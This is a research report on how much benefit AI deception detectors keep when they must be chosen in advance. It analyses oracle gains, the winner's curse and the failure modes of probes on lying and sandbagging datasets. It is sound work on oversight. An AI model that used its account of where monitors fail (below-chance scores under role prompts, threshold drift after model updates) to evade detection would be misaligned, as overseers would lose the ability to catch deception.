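# How much of a detector's gain remains when it must be chosen before the results are known

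## What is compared: default, best fixed, oracle and a priori choices

A safety detector assigns a suspicion score to an input to an AI system or a transcript of the system's behaviour. A high score marks the item as a likely case of deception, sabotage or other harmful behaviour. Some detectors are language models that grade transcripts. Others are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A detector used on a deployed system is usually called a monitor. Researchers compare detectors on test scenarios, each a dataset or setting with its own kind of bad behaviour, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or lying under pressure.

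The winner often changes from one scenario to the next. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on two kinds of lie: lies that a prompt had asked for, and lies from models that the researchers had fine-tuned to hide a belief and deny it. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, on which guessing gets 0.5. On prompted lies the median was 0.85 for the Apollo probe, which learns from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and 0.85 for a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The Did-You-Lie probe, which uses activations from the moment the model answers the question whether it lied, came last of the three with 0.81. On trained lies it came first with 0.65, while the Apollo probe fell to 0.52 and the unrelated-questions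 classifier to 0.50. (A fourth detector, a language model with access to the liar's chain of thought, got 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the chain of thought.)

Someone who has to install one monitor must choose it before seeing the results, and there may be no test for the behaviour it needs to catch. A paper that reports the best detector in each scenario therefore reports a gain that a deployer may not get. The choice can remain unclear even after the results are known. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes that spot requests for help with cyberattacks, reports that large error bars made it hard to recommend one probe architecture.

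### Scoring a detector

The most common measure in this literature is AUC, the probability that a random bad example gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one. Suppose a detector gives two bad transcripts scores of 8 and 5, and three good transcripts 6, 3 and 1. The bad transcript scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs (all but 5 against 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores every bad example above every good one gets 1.

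A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of good examples that the detector flags at that threshold. With the threshold at 4, the detector in the example flags both bad transcripts and the good one that scored 6, so its false-positive rate is one in three. With the threshold at 7, it raises no false alarms but misses one of the two bad transcripts.

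AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a deployer who gains AUC still has to find a threshold that keeps working when the scores shift. If every score in the example rises by 2, the AUC is still 5/6, but at the old threshold of 4 the detector now flags two good transcripts out of three. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on real probes. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

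### Four choices in one example

This example compares a default detector, D, with two alternatives, A and B, in four scenarios, S1 to S4. The entries are AUCs, invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Choice | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Oracle selection | 0.85 (A) | 0.80 (A) | 0.82 (B) | 0.78 (B) | 0.8125 |

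The default detector is the one a deployer would use without any selection, usually a published recipe with its standard settings. The best fixed detector is the one with the highest average over all scenarios, here A with 0.74. Oracle selection picks the best-scoring detector in each scenario after seeing the scores. Its mean is 0.8125, and the oracle gain, the oracle mean minus the default mean, is 0.1125. Using A everywhere gains 0.04 over the default, which is 36% of the oracle gain. The order is the same in a published study of probes that detect deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports mean AUCs of 0.689 for the default, 0.721 for the best single probe and 0.797 for the oracle.

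In practice, a deployer can only select a priori, using information available before the scenario's test results. A selection rule is a stated procedure for doing this, such as "use B where the system might hide an ability, and A everywhere else". A rule that picks correctly in S1, S2 and S3 but wrongly takes A in S4 averages 0.7825. A rule that is also right three times out of four but wrongly takes B in S1 averages only 0.755, because B is much worse than A there. How often a rule picks correctly is therefore a poor summary of its value. Selection can also make results worse than the default. A rule that picked the worse of A and B every time would average 0.6475, well below the default's mean.

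The choice of score matters as much as the choice of detector. The medians of Cooney and colleagues show this when the Apollo probe is the default and results are averaged over prompted and trained lies. In balanced accuracy, the Apollo probe averages 0.685, the Did-You-Lie probe is the best fixed detector with 0.73, and oracle selection among the three detectors gets 0.75, an oracle gain of 0.065. In AUC, the medians on prompted and trained lies were 0.91 and 0.75 for the Apollo probe, 0.87 and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and 0.93 and 0.62 for the unrelated-questions classifier. The Apollo probe is then the best fixed detector with an average of 0.83, and the oracle gets 0.84, a gain of only 0.01. Averages of medians are rough, but the difference between the two gains is large. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, which the researchers had set on answers to everyday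 instructions. Most of the apparent benefit of switching detectors therefore seems to come from where those thresholds fell on the new kind of lie, and little from better ranking.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Choosing a detector before the results are known is a case of what computer scientists call the algorithm selection problem. Rice (1975) named and formalized it in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue technical report that appeared in the series *Advances in Computers* in 1976. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) defines the problem as finding the mapping from problem instances to algorithms that has the best expected performance, given a distribution of instances, a set of algorithms and a performance measure. In this report, the instances are scenarios, the algorithms are detectors and the mapping is a selection rule.

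ASlib is a public library of datasets for testing such mappings, and it supplies the two standard reference points. The "single best solver" has the best average performance over all instances and corresponds to the best fixed detector. The "virtual best solver" is an imaginary solver that matches the best real solver on each instance, and it corresponds to oracle selection. Bischl and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2014 competition for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The best of the 35 entries solved 77% of the 300 instances. Choosing the best entry for each instance would have solved 92%.

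The survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes selecting one algorithm for a whole set of instances from selecting one for each instance. Finding the best fixed algorithm requires only a representative set of past instances. Selecting per instance also requires features of the new instance that take little compute and help predict which algorithm will do well on it. Detector selection needs such features too, but has far fewer examples to learn from. The ASlib datasets hold between 296 and 4,642 instances each, while Natarajan and colleagues had ten deception datasets, each of which counts as one scenario.

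### Surviving share and gap closed

Two ratios express how much of an oracle gain an a priori choice keeps. They differ only in the baseline:

surviving share = (a priori mean − default mean) / (oracle mean − default mean)

gap closed = (a priori mean − best fixed mean) / (oracle mean − best fixed mean)

In the running example the denominators are 0.1125 and 0.0725.

| A priori choice | Mean AUC | Surviving share | Gap closed |
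|---|---|---|---|
| D everywhere | 0.70 | 0% | −55% |
| B everywhere | 0.72 | 18% | −28% |
| A everywhere | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| A and B by rule, wrong only in S1 | 0.755 | 49% | 21% |
| A and B by rule, wrong only in S4 | 0.7825 | 73% | 59% |

With its one mistake in S1, the rule keeps about half of the gain as measured by the surviving share, and about a fifth as measured by gap closed. The surviving share is useful to a deployer who currently runs the default and wants to know what a switch would bring. Gap closed counts only the gain beyond the best fixed detector, so it isolates the value of knowing something about the scenario. The surviving share equals f + (1 − f) × gap closed, where f is the share of the gain that the best fixed detector keeps, here 36%.

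A weak default makes the surviving share look larger. If D had scored 0.60 in every scenario, the oracle gain would have been 0.2125, and the rule with its one mistake in S4 would have kept 86% of it instead of 73%, with the same picks and the same AUCs. A strong baseline has the opposite effect. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (Tornede, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) studies the choice among algorithm selectors. The gap between baseline and oracle is smaller there, because the best single selector is much harder to beat than the best single solver, and the oracle is usually worse too, since it can only use algorithms that some selector picks.

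Algorithm selection results are nearly always given as the percentage of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle that is closed, or the percentage that remains. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, report the gap that remains, so 0 means oracle performance and 1 means no better than the single best solver. The winning system of 2017 left 38% of the gap on average, so it closed 62%. Kerschke and colleagues put the range for leading systems at 25% to 96%. Comparing such a figure with a surviving share for deception probes requires knowing f.

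Both ratios become unreliable when the denominator is small. *On the Evaluation of (Meta-)solver Approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2023) notes that gap closed cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. On one dataset of travelling-salesperson problems, the single best solver already solved 99.65% of what the virtual best solver could. A selection system that still solved more than 90% of the instances got a gap closed of −19.16 there, and it would take about 20 perfect scores on other datasets to offset that. The same problem arises when comparing language models. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), picking the best model and prompting style for each benchmark gives 0.796, against 0.776 for the best fixed combination. A rule that scored 0.782 would close 30% of that 0.020 gap and a rule that scored 0.770 would close −30%, though their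 scores differ by only 0.012. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), which studies methods that route each question to one of several language models, treats the ratio as secondary for this reason. Any percentage should be reported together with the plain difference in AUC.

The best fixed detector also depends on which results are used to pick it. Lindauer and colleagues define the single best solver on the training instances, so someone could have chosen it in advance. But Amadini and colleagues note that the 2015 competition computed it on training and test instances together, and that the 2017 organisers first used the test instances and later amended the results to use the training instances. In the running example, A is picked using the same scenarios on which it scores 0.74. A deployer who had seen only S3 and S4 would have picked B.

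### The four parts of an oracle gain

A deployer can obtain only part of an oracle gain, and nobody can obtain the rest. Separating the two parts requires the concept of a detector's true AUC in a scenario, which is the AUC it would have with unlimited test examples. Measured AUCs scatter around this value.

Suppose that the measured values for D are exact, and that the true values are 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.68 for A and 0.64, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.77 for B, all within 0.02 of the measured ones. Suppose also that, judged by everything known beforehand, S4 looks just like S1 and S2, and only S3 stands out. Any rule must then treat S1, S2 and S4 alike. The best such rule uses A for those three and B for S3, for a true mean of 0.7775. The same picks got 0.7825 on the measured values, which includes a little luck. True oracle selection would give 0.80. The reported gain of 0.1125 then splits as follows.

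| Part | How to compute it | AUC | Share of oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One better fixed detector | 0.74 − 0.70 | 0.0400 | 36% |
| Real scenario differences, predictable beforehand | 0.7775 − 0.74 | 0.0375 | 33% |
| Real scenario differences, not predictable | 0.80 − 0.7775 | 0.0225 | 20% |
| Chance | 0.8125 − 0.80 | 0.0125 | 11% |

A deployer with this information can keep at most 69% of the oracle gain. More information might make some of the unpredictable 20% achievable, but not the remaining 11%, which was never a real gain in AUC.

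This report follows Shihab and colleagues in separating predictable from unpredictable differences. They distinguish the gain of an oracle that sees the outcomes, the best gain that any rule could achieve using a stated signal known beforehand, and the gain that a particular trained rule achieves on new data. They prove that the best gain from the signal lies between zero and the oracle gain, and that it is zero exactly when the best fixed model has the best expected result whatever the signal shows. A large oracle gain is therefore not evidence that anyone could have known in advance which detector to use. Nor does the failure of one selection rule prove that the differences are unpredictable, because a better rule might use the same information well. How much is predictable also depends on the signal, so the split is different for a one-line description of the threat than for fifty labelled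 transcripts from the scenario.

Part of an oracle's gain can be chance because of the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to overstate the true quality of what was picked. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, illustrate this with a portfolio of identical copies of one randomised solver. Choosing among copies cannot help, yet an oracle that takes the fastest of their single runs looks faster with every copy added. In their tests with real solvers, the penalised average running time was 21,350 seconds for the single best solver, 5,961 for the usual oracle, and 8,367 for an oracle that selects the solver with the best average over 50 runs. Chance therefore accounted for 2,406 of the 15,389 seconds between the single best solver and the usual oracle, or about 16%.

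With detectors, the noise comes mostly from small test sets, and sometimes from the detector itself, since a language model that samples its answers can grade the same transcript differently on different runs. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) examines the equivalent problem for question answering, using 30 stored responses from each of 11 models to every question. An oracle that gives credit whenever any recorded answer is right does not measure the best single choice, because its score also depends on how often the models succeed together. If two models each answer a question correctly half the time, committing to either one beforehand yields 50%. The oracle scores 50% if the models always succeed and fail together, 75% if their successes are independent, and 100% if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

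An oracle can do well while every selection rule disappoints, either because of chance or because of real but unpredictable differences. In the 2015 competition, the virtual best solver was 12 times as fast as the single best on a dataset of random logical formulas, but most of the entered systems did no better than the single best. Lindauer and colleagues attributed this mainly to noise, since the data came from one run of each highly randomised solver, and planned to withdraw the dataset. Distinguishing chance from unpredictable differences requires repeated measurements or some substitute for them.

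## Reading a reported oracle gain: probes for deception

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of probes to detect deception by a single language model and compared them on ten datasets. They published the final version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which is quoted earlier. In that version, the mean AUC is 0.689 for the default probe, 0.721 for the best single probe and 0.797 for the oracle. The best single probe therefore keeps 0.032 of the oracle's gain of 0.108 over the default probe, or 30%.

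The researchers conclude that organisations should match their probes to the kind of deception they fear. That advice works only if someone who knows the kind of deception can pick a good probe for it without having seen any scores, and the published results do not show whether this is possible.

### How an instruction-pair probe works

An instruction-pair probe is trained to distinguish two instructions using the activations that follow them. This study's default is the version Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, which is the Apollo probe in the comparison by Cooney and colleagues. Building one takes four steps.

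1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it twice as the model's own answer, once after the system prompt (the standing instruction that opens a conversation) "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and once after the same prompt with a deceptive person.
3. Record the activations at one layer for every token, or word fragment, of the answer except the last five.
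4. Fit a logistic regression. It finds weights w and a constant b such that 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for activations h that follow the deceptive prompt and close to 0 for those that follow the honest one.

To score a new response, the researchers average over its tokens, again leaving out the last five. Both copies of a training statement contain the same words, so the classifier cannot separate them by wording. Cutting the last five tokens from a training statement also hides whether it is true, since "The blue whale is the" could continue with "largest" or "smallest".

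Such a probe requires about 200 statements and two short prompts, but no examples of real deception. Matching probes to threats is therefore attractive, because anyone who can describe a threat in a sentence can build a probe for it in advance.

The drawback is that the training label records which instruction the model received, and a model can lie under an honest instruction or tell the truth under a deceptive one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" when both instructions are equally common:

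agreement = ½ × [(1 − lie rate under the honest instruction) + lie rate under the deceptive instruction]

If a model lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, and each instruction is used equally often, the instruction label matches whether the response is a lie in 75% of cases. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no answer, so none could be a lie, and probes still separated the two instructions. A probe can therefore get a high AUC at telling the instructions apart without detecting lies.

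The default probe's published results are also weaker than they first appeared. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code did not set the threshold the way the paper described. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the comparison here, which uses AUC.

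### The probes and the ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They first trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompt, the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens. The prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. They then varied only the prompt, reading all activations from layer 20.

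This analysis shows that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal, but not that different datasets need different prompts. A single prompt that was best on every dataset could produce the same 70.6%. Evidence for switching prompts would be a ranking that changes from dataset to dataset, which the analysis could not show because it did not include the dataset as a factor.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote two groups of prompt pairs:

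- Deception types. There are 16 pairs, one for each type in a taxonomy from a 1991 book edited by Druckman and Bjork. The types include white lie, evasion, concealment, forgery, hoax and overt lie. In the concealment pair, the deceptive prompt reads "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context." Seven further pairs serve as controls and describe behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking, role-play and protecting privacy.
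- Framing variants. These 34 pairs state the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways, for instance as an identity, a role, a short command or the same command repeated several times. The default wording is one of the 34.

The test data are responses that Gemma produced. Five of the ten datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie and separately checks what they believe.

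| Dataset | Honest | Deceptive | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK provided facts | 83 | 191 | An incentive to lie about facts in the prompt |
| MASK known facts | 84 | 125 | Pressure to lie about general knowledge |
| MASK doubling down | 84 | 125 | Pressure to stand by such a lie |
| MASK continuations | 87 | 89 | Continuing a deceptive text |
| MASK disinformation | 31 | 94 | Producing disinformation |
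| Convincing Game | 163 | 397 | Convincing a user of a claim |
| Harm Pressure Choice | 878 | 22 | Answering wrongly to prevent harm |
| Instructed Deception | 100 | 100 | Following an instruction to deceive |
| Sandbagging | 74 | 127 | Underperforming on a capability test |
| AI Liar | 27 | 27 | A fictional scenario with an incentive to lie |

Some of these counts are doubtful. The paper gives a total of 204 for both MASK known facts and MASK doubling down, although the classes add up to 209. For Harm Pressure Choice it gives 1,136, although the classes add up to 900. The AUC on that dataset depends on only 22 lies, if that count is right.

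Some labels in Harm Pressure Choice may also be wrong. The dataset consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and a wrong answer is labelled a lie if the model answers correctly when the question sounds harmless. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers marked as correct, using samples from Llama 3.3 70B rather than Gemma. The checker disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The error rate may differ for Gemma's responses, but the questions come from the same source. Label errors limit how well any probe can score.

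### How the researchers chose the two winners

To choose the single best probe, Natarajan and colleagues set aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets: AI Liar, Convincing Game and Instructed Deception. They did not reuse these responses for the final scores. For the other seven datasets this was a genuine a priori choice. For the three that supplied the responses, the choice drew on labelled examples from the same scenario, which a deployer may not have. (AI Liar has only 54 responses in the table. Either the table counts what remained after the researchers took 50 out, or the final AUC on that dataset comes from two honest and two deceptive responses.)

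The three datasets were also a narrow basis for the choice. None comes from MASK or involves sandbagging, the settings with the largest gains from switching. On Convincing Game the default already scores 0.984, which leaves little room for a better probe to score higher.

For the oracle, the researchers ran all the deception-type probes on each dataset and reported the best result, which the final abstract openly calls a "post-hoc oracle analysis". The results describe the single best probe as having the best mean "without using taxonomy", so it apparently came from the 34 framing variants, while the oracle chose among deception types. The difference of 0.076 between them therefore combines the benefit of switching probes between datasets with the benefit of a different set of prompts.

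This matters because the best fixed detector may be a deception-type probe. If the overt-lie probe had an average AUC of 0.76 over all ten datasets, for example, a deployer could keep 66% of the oracle gain by using that one probe everywhere. The researchers must have computed the AUC of every deception-type probe on every dataset to find the best one for each. Averaging each probe's AUCs across the datasets would show how well it does as a fixed detector.

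The study hints that one probe could work for many kinds of deception. Its researchers grouped the probes by how strongly their scores correlated and found five clusters. One contains evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, so these six probes score responses in nearly the same way. Another contains bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth and pressure dishonesty, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.90. This second cluster includes the paper's main examples of different deception needing different probes, which are pressure dishonesty, the best probe on MASK known facts, and concealment, which does well on sandbagging. A correlation of 0.52 leaves room for real differences, but these examples do not rule out a single probe that does well on both MASK known facts and sandbagging.

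The paper also stresses that at least one deception-type probe beat the default on every dataset. Taking the best of many scores makes this likely even if no probe is better than any other. If 16 probes and the default were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best probe would beat the default 16 times out of 17 on one dataset, and on all ten datasets with a probability of about 55%. This figure is rough because the errors are not independent. The size of the gains is better evidence of real differences than the number of datasets that improved.

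### One dataset supplies 30% of the gain

The gains are very uneven. Their standard deviation across the ten datasets is 0.088, not much less than their mean.

| Dataset | Default | Best type probe | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 | 30% |
| MASK doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 | 15% |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 | 13% |
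| MASK disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 | 5% |
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Other five, on average | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 37% together |

Without MASK known facts, the mean gain over the remaining nine datasets is 0.084. This dataset affects the paper's reported relative gain of 20.5% even more. That figure is consistent with an average of ten separate percentage gains, including 86.3% for MASK known facts. The oracle mean itself is only 15.7% higher than the default mean.

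On this dataset the default gets 0.374, so it usually gives honest responses higher suspicion scores than lies. Reversing its scores would raise this to 0.626, because every wrongly ordered pair would then be in the right order. That alone would produce 0.252 of the 0.323 gain, and the best type probe would add only 0.071. With this one reversal, the default's mean over the ten datasets would be 0.714 and the oracle gain would be 0.083.

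Jayabahu shows how such a reversal can arise. In a simple game, a model had to tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit is always the same as the answer the task calls for, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe tracks. The two are always opposite in conversations with rivals. On a version of Gemma that had learned to deceive every rival, the probe's AUC in those conversations was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the true bit. The game has one-token answers and states the bit in the prompt, and Jayabahu does not claim it explains the 0.374.

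Natarajan and colleagues explain their own case similarly, suggesting that the default probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the model's role requires a lie. Many MASK prompts assign a role like this, for example company spokesperson. In one example about Boeing, the default probe flagged the truthful answer, but the overt-lie probe did not.

Later experiments on a larger model support this reading. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play people who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. A default-style probe reached an AUC of 0.862 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed the role prompt. When both followed the role prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438. They also built a test in which the correct answer to an arithmetic question broke a formatting rule and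 the wrong answer obeyed it. The probe scored 0.170 on this test, so it mostly reacted to the broken rule. Such a probe would score below chance whenever answering honestly means disobeying an instruction.

However, a deployer cannot reverse the default everywhere, because that would turn its 0.984 on Convincing Game into 0.016. Deciding where to reverse it requires labelled examples or a correct theory of when the probe goes wrong, so reversal is also a form of selection. The calculation mainly shows that much of the gain on this dataset comes from avoiding a specific fault of the default. A deployer who knew about the fault might avoid it with one better probe for all scenarios.

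### Two checks on whether the gain is reachable

The final version of the study includes two checks on the oracle gain. In one, Natarajan and colleagues created synthetic data for each of the 16 deception types and tested the probe for that type on it. The matched probe beat the default for 12 types and was among the top three for 8.

The top-three result is better evidence for matching than the 12 cases in which the matched probe beat the default, because an unmatched probe may beat the default just as often. If 16 probes competed and names and data were paired at random, about three matched probes would reach the top three, so eight is well above chance. But the matched probe still missed the top three for half of the types, even though the type was known exactly and the data had been made to fit it.

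Real scenarios are not labelled with one of the 16 types, and differences between types may be weaker in them. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with two types, fabrication and omission. Classifiers trained on deception that a prompt had asked for sorted new responses into fabrication, omission and honesty. They classified all the new instructed responses correctly. When the model had deceived without being told to, they identified only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions, compared with 33% for random guessing. Probes that only separated deceptive from honest responses transferred much better, with an AUC of 0.918. The study covers one model, and a language model labelled the spontaneous responses, but it gives a reason to doubt that success on synthetic types carries over to matching in real scenarios.

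For the other check, Natarajan and colleagues split each real dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and looked at its rank on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of cases. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, but on one MASK dataset it was 0.20.

If all probes were equally good, the winner on one half would rarely win on the other (about 6% of the time with 16 independent probes). So the probes do differ in quality on these datasets, although the ranking on that one MASK dataset was mostly noise. The check measures selection with labels, since whoever picks the winner on one half has labelled examples from the same scenario. It does not measure how well a deployer could choose from a description.

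Ranks also reveal little about how much AUC a wrong choice loses. Picking the runner-up instead of the winner loses almost nothing if both come from the cluster with correlations up to 0.97, but a wrong choice may lose a great deal on MASK known facts. A deployer needs to know the mean AUC on the ten real datasets when someone picks each probe from a description of the scenario, which neither check reports.

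### The case for matching a probe to the threat

Despite these gaps, there are good arguments for the advice to match. The default probe's scores range from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten datasets, so a good average gives little assurance that it will detect any particular threat. Excellent detection on Convincing Game doesn't help a company worried about hidden capabilities if its probe scores 0.518 on sandbagging, which is close to chance.

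Deployers often know something in advance about the deception they need to detect. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities knows to look for sandbagging, and a company running a sales assistant can guess that the model may be under pressure to give the convenient answer. Some of the winning probes also fit their datasets. The pressure-dishonesty prompt tells the model to give "the more favorable or convenient answer", and its probe wins on a dataset about lying under pressure. The researchers recommend defining a threat, writing prompts for it and validating the probe on scenarios that match it, rather than trusting the probe's name. They also suggest considering several specialised probes together.

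The semantic fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers described it after they knew which probes did best. With 16 names to choose from, they could find a plausible explanation for many outcomes. Sandbagging, for example, fits concealment because the model hides an ability, overt lie because it gives answers it knows to be wrong, and pretense because it pretends to be less able than it is. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may succeed because of some feature of its prompt unrelated to the deception type.

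In the same study, probes did much better when trained on labelled data from the scenario. Separate probes trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20% reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The layer-20 activations therefore contain nearly everything needed to separate honest from deceptive responses within a dataset, and the oracle's 0.797 reflects the limits of this set of prompts. These probes may partly rely on features peculiar to a dataset, such as its topics or phrasing, so they may not work on the same kind of deception elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that someone with labelled examples should consider training a probe on them before using them to choose among ready-made probes.

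### Later studies improve the single probe

Later studies have mostly pursued better general detectors. Cooney and colleagues came closest to a direct follow-up when they retrained the default probe on the more varied prompt pairs from this study and tested it on their own dataset of prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The new probe was better on 10 of the 32 models, worse on 19 and equal on 3. On Gemma 2 9B, the model in the original study, balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Pooling the prompts is therefore not a reliable way to get the benefit of all of them. But the experiment does not test matching, because the researchers trained one probe on all the prompts instead of choosing among separate probes.

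von Klinski and colleagues had more success by changing the training data. They trained a single linear probe on simple facts and added examples in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that being truthful and being obedient come apart. On Llama 3.3 70B they compared it with nine earlier probes on five tests: the two with role-players described above, the formatting test, and tests that separate truth from likely wording and from a character's beliefs. Averaging their results over the five tests gives the following AUCs.

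| Choice | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Default-style instruction-pair probe | 0.523 |
| Best fixed earlier probe | 0.736 |
| Oracle selection among the nine earlier probes | 0.960 |
| New single probe | 0.991 |

Here one new, fixed probe beats an oracle that picks the best earlier probe for each test. An oracle's score is a ceiling only for the detectors it can choose from, and a large oracle gain may mean that they all share correctable faults. But the comparison favours the new probe, because its designers built its training data to remove the same confusions that three of the tests measure. The two role-play tests depend less on that design, and the new probe scored at least 0.976 on both.

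In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) cite Natarajan and colleagues and argue that the diversity of deception calls for richer datasets and more flexible probes. They trained general probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of deception. The best reached an AUC of 0.987 at spotting sabotage by AI agents in settings absent from the training data, and performance was still rising when they ran out of training data. So the finding that one probe does not catch everything holds for linear probes trained on about 200 facts, but may not hold for larger probes trained on broad data. No one has compared a general probe of this kind with specialised probes trained on equally large data.

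### A blind matching experiment

None of these follow-ups involves choosing a probe from a description and then looking up its score. Natarajan and colleagues could do this with the results they already have and almost no extra work.

1. Fix the set of probes. It should contain the deception types and the framing variants, so that the matched choice, the best fixed probe and the oracle all draw on the same candidates.
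2. Describe each of the ten datasets in a sentence or two, as a deployer might describe a threat. The descriptions contain no scores and no labelled responses, and their writer has not seen which probes won.
3. Give the descriptions and the prompt pairs to several people who do not know the results. Each person picks one probe per dataset, and the organisers record the picks before anyone looks up a score. A language model can also take part, if its training data end before February 2026, when the first version of the paper named several winners.
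4. Look up the AUC of every pick and average over the ten datasets.
5. Compare this average with that of the best fixed probe, chosen for each dataset by its mean score on the other nine.
6. Shuffle each person's picks among the datasets many times and compute the average again.

The shuffled picks show whether matching probes to datasets helps. Suppose the unshuffled picks average 0.76, a surviving share of 66%. If the shuffled picks average 0.75, nearly all of the gain comes from using deception-type probes, and it hardly matters which one goes with which dataset. If the shuffled picks average 0.70, most of the gain comes from the matching.

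The result is hard to predict because a description can fit several probes. For MASK disinformation, a person could reasonably choose counterfeit (whose prompt is about fake sources), forgery (fabricated evidence) or hoax (made-up things presented as real). These probes belong to different clusters, so they score responses differently, and the choice among them could affect the result. Having several people choose would also show how often they agree.

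Ten datasets would give only a rough answer. If the gain from matching varies between datasets as much as the oracle gain does, with a standard deviation of 0.088, the standard error of its mean is about 0.028. This is small enough to distinguish a surviving share near 100% from one near zero, but not 30% from 60%. The true uncertainty is larger, because five of the ten datasets come from MASK and probably resemble one another. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take almost 80 independent scenarios.

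## Measuring how much of an oracle gain is chance

The winner's curse produces an apparent oracle gain even when all detectors are equally good. This false gain depends on the noise in the scores, the overlap between the detectors' errors and the number of detectors. A researcher with the test results can estimate all three and work out how large a gain chance alone would produce.

### The expected size of the winner's curse

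Suppose K detectors have the same true AUC, θ, in a scenario. Each measured AUC misses θ by a random error with standard deviation s. The errors of any two detectors have a correlation r, which is usually positive because all the detectors face the same examples, and an unusually easy set raises every score. With normally distributed errors, the measured AUC of detector k is

X_k = θ + s√r · Z₀ + s√(1−r) · Z_k

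where Z₀ and all the Z_k are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Z₀ is the luck that all detectors share, and Z_k is the luck of detector k alone. Shared luck moves all the scores together, so it cannot change which one is highest, and it averages to zero over many tests. The expected best score is therefore

E[best X_k] = θ + s√(1−r) · E_K

where E_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. An equally good default has an expected score of θ, so s√(1−r) · E_K is also the expected oracle gain over the default.

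Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral from which E_K follows:

E_K = K ∫ x · Φ(x)^(K−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the K draws can be the largest, and a draw at x is the largest if the other K − 1 all fall below it. The result is 0.56 for two detectors, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. Going from 16 detectors to 50 raises the chance gain by only about 27%.

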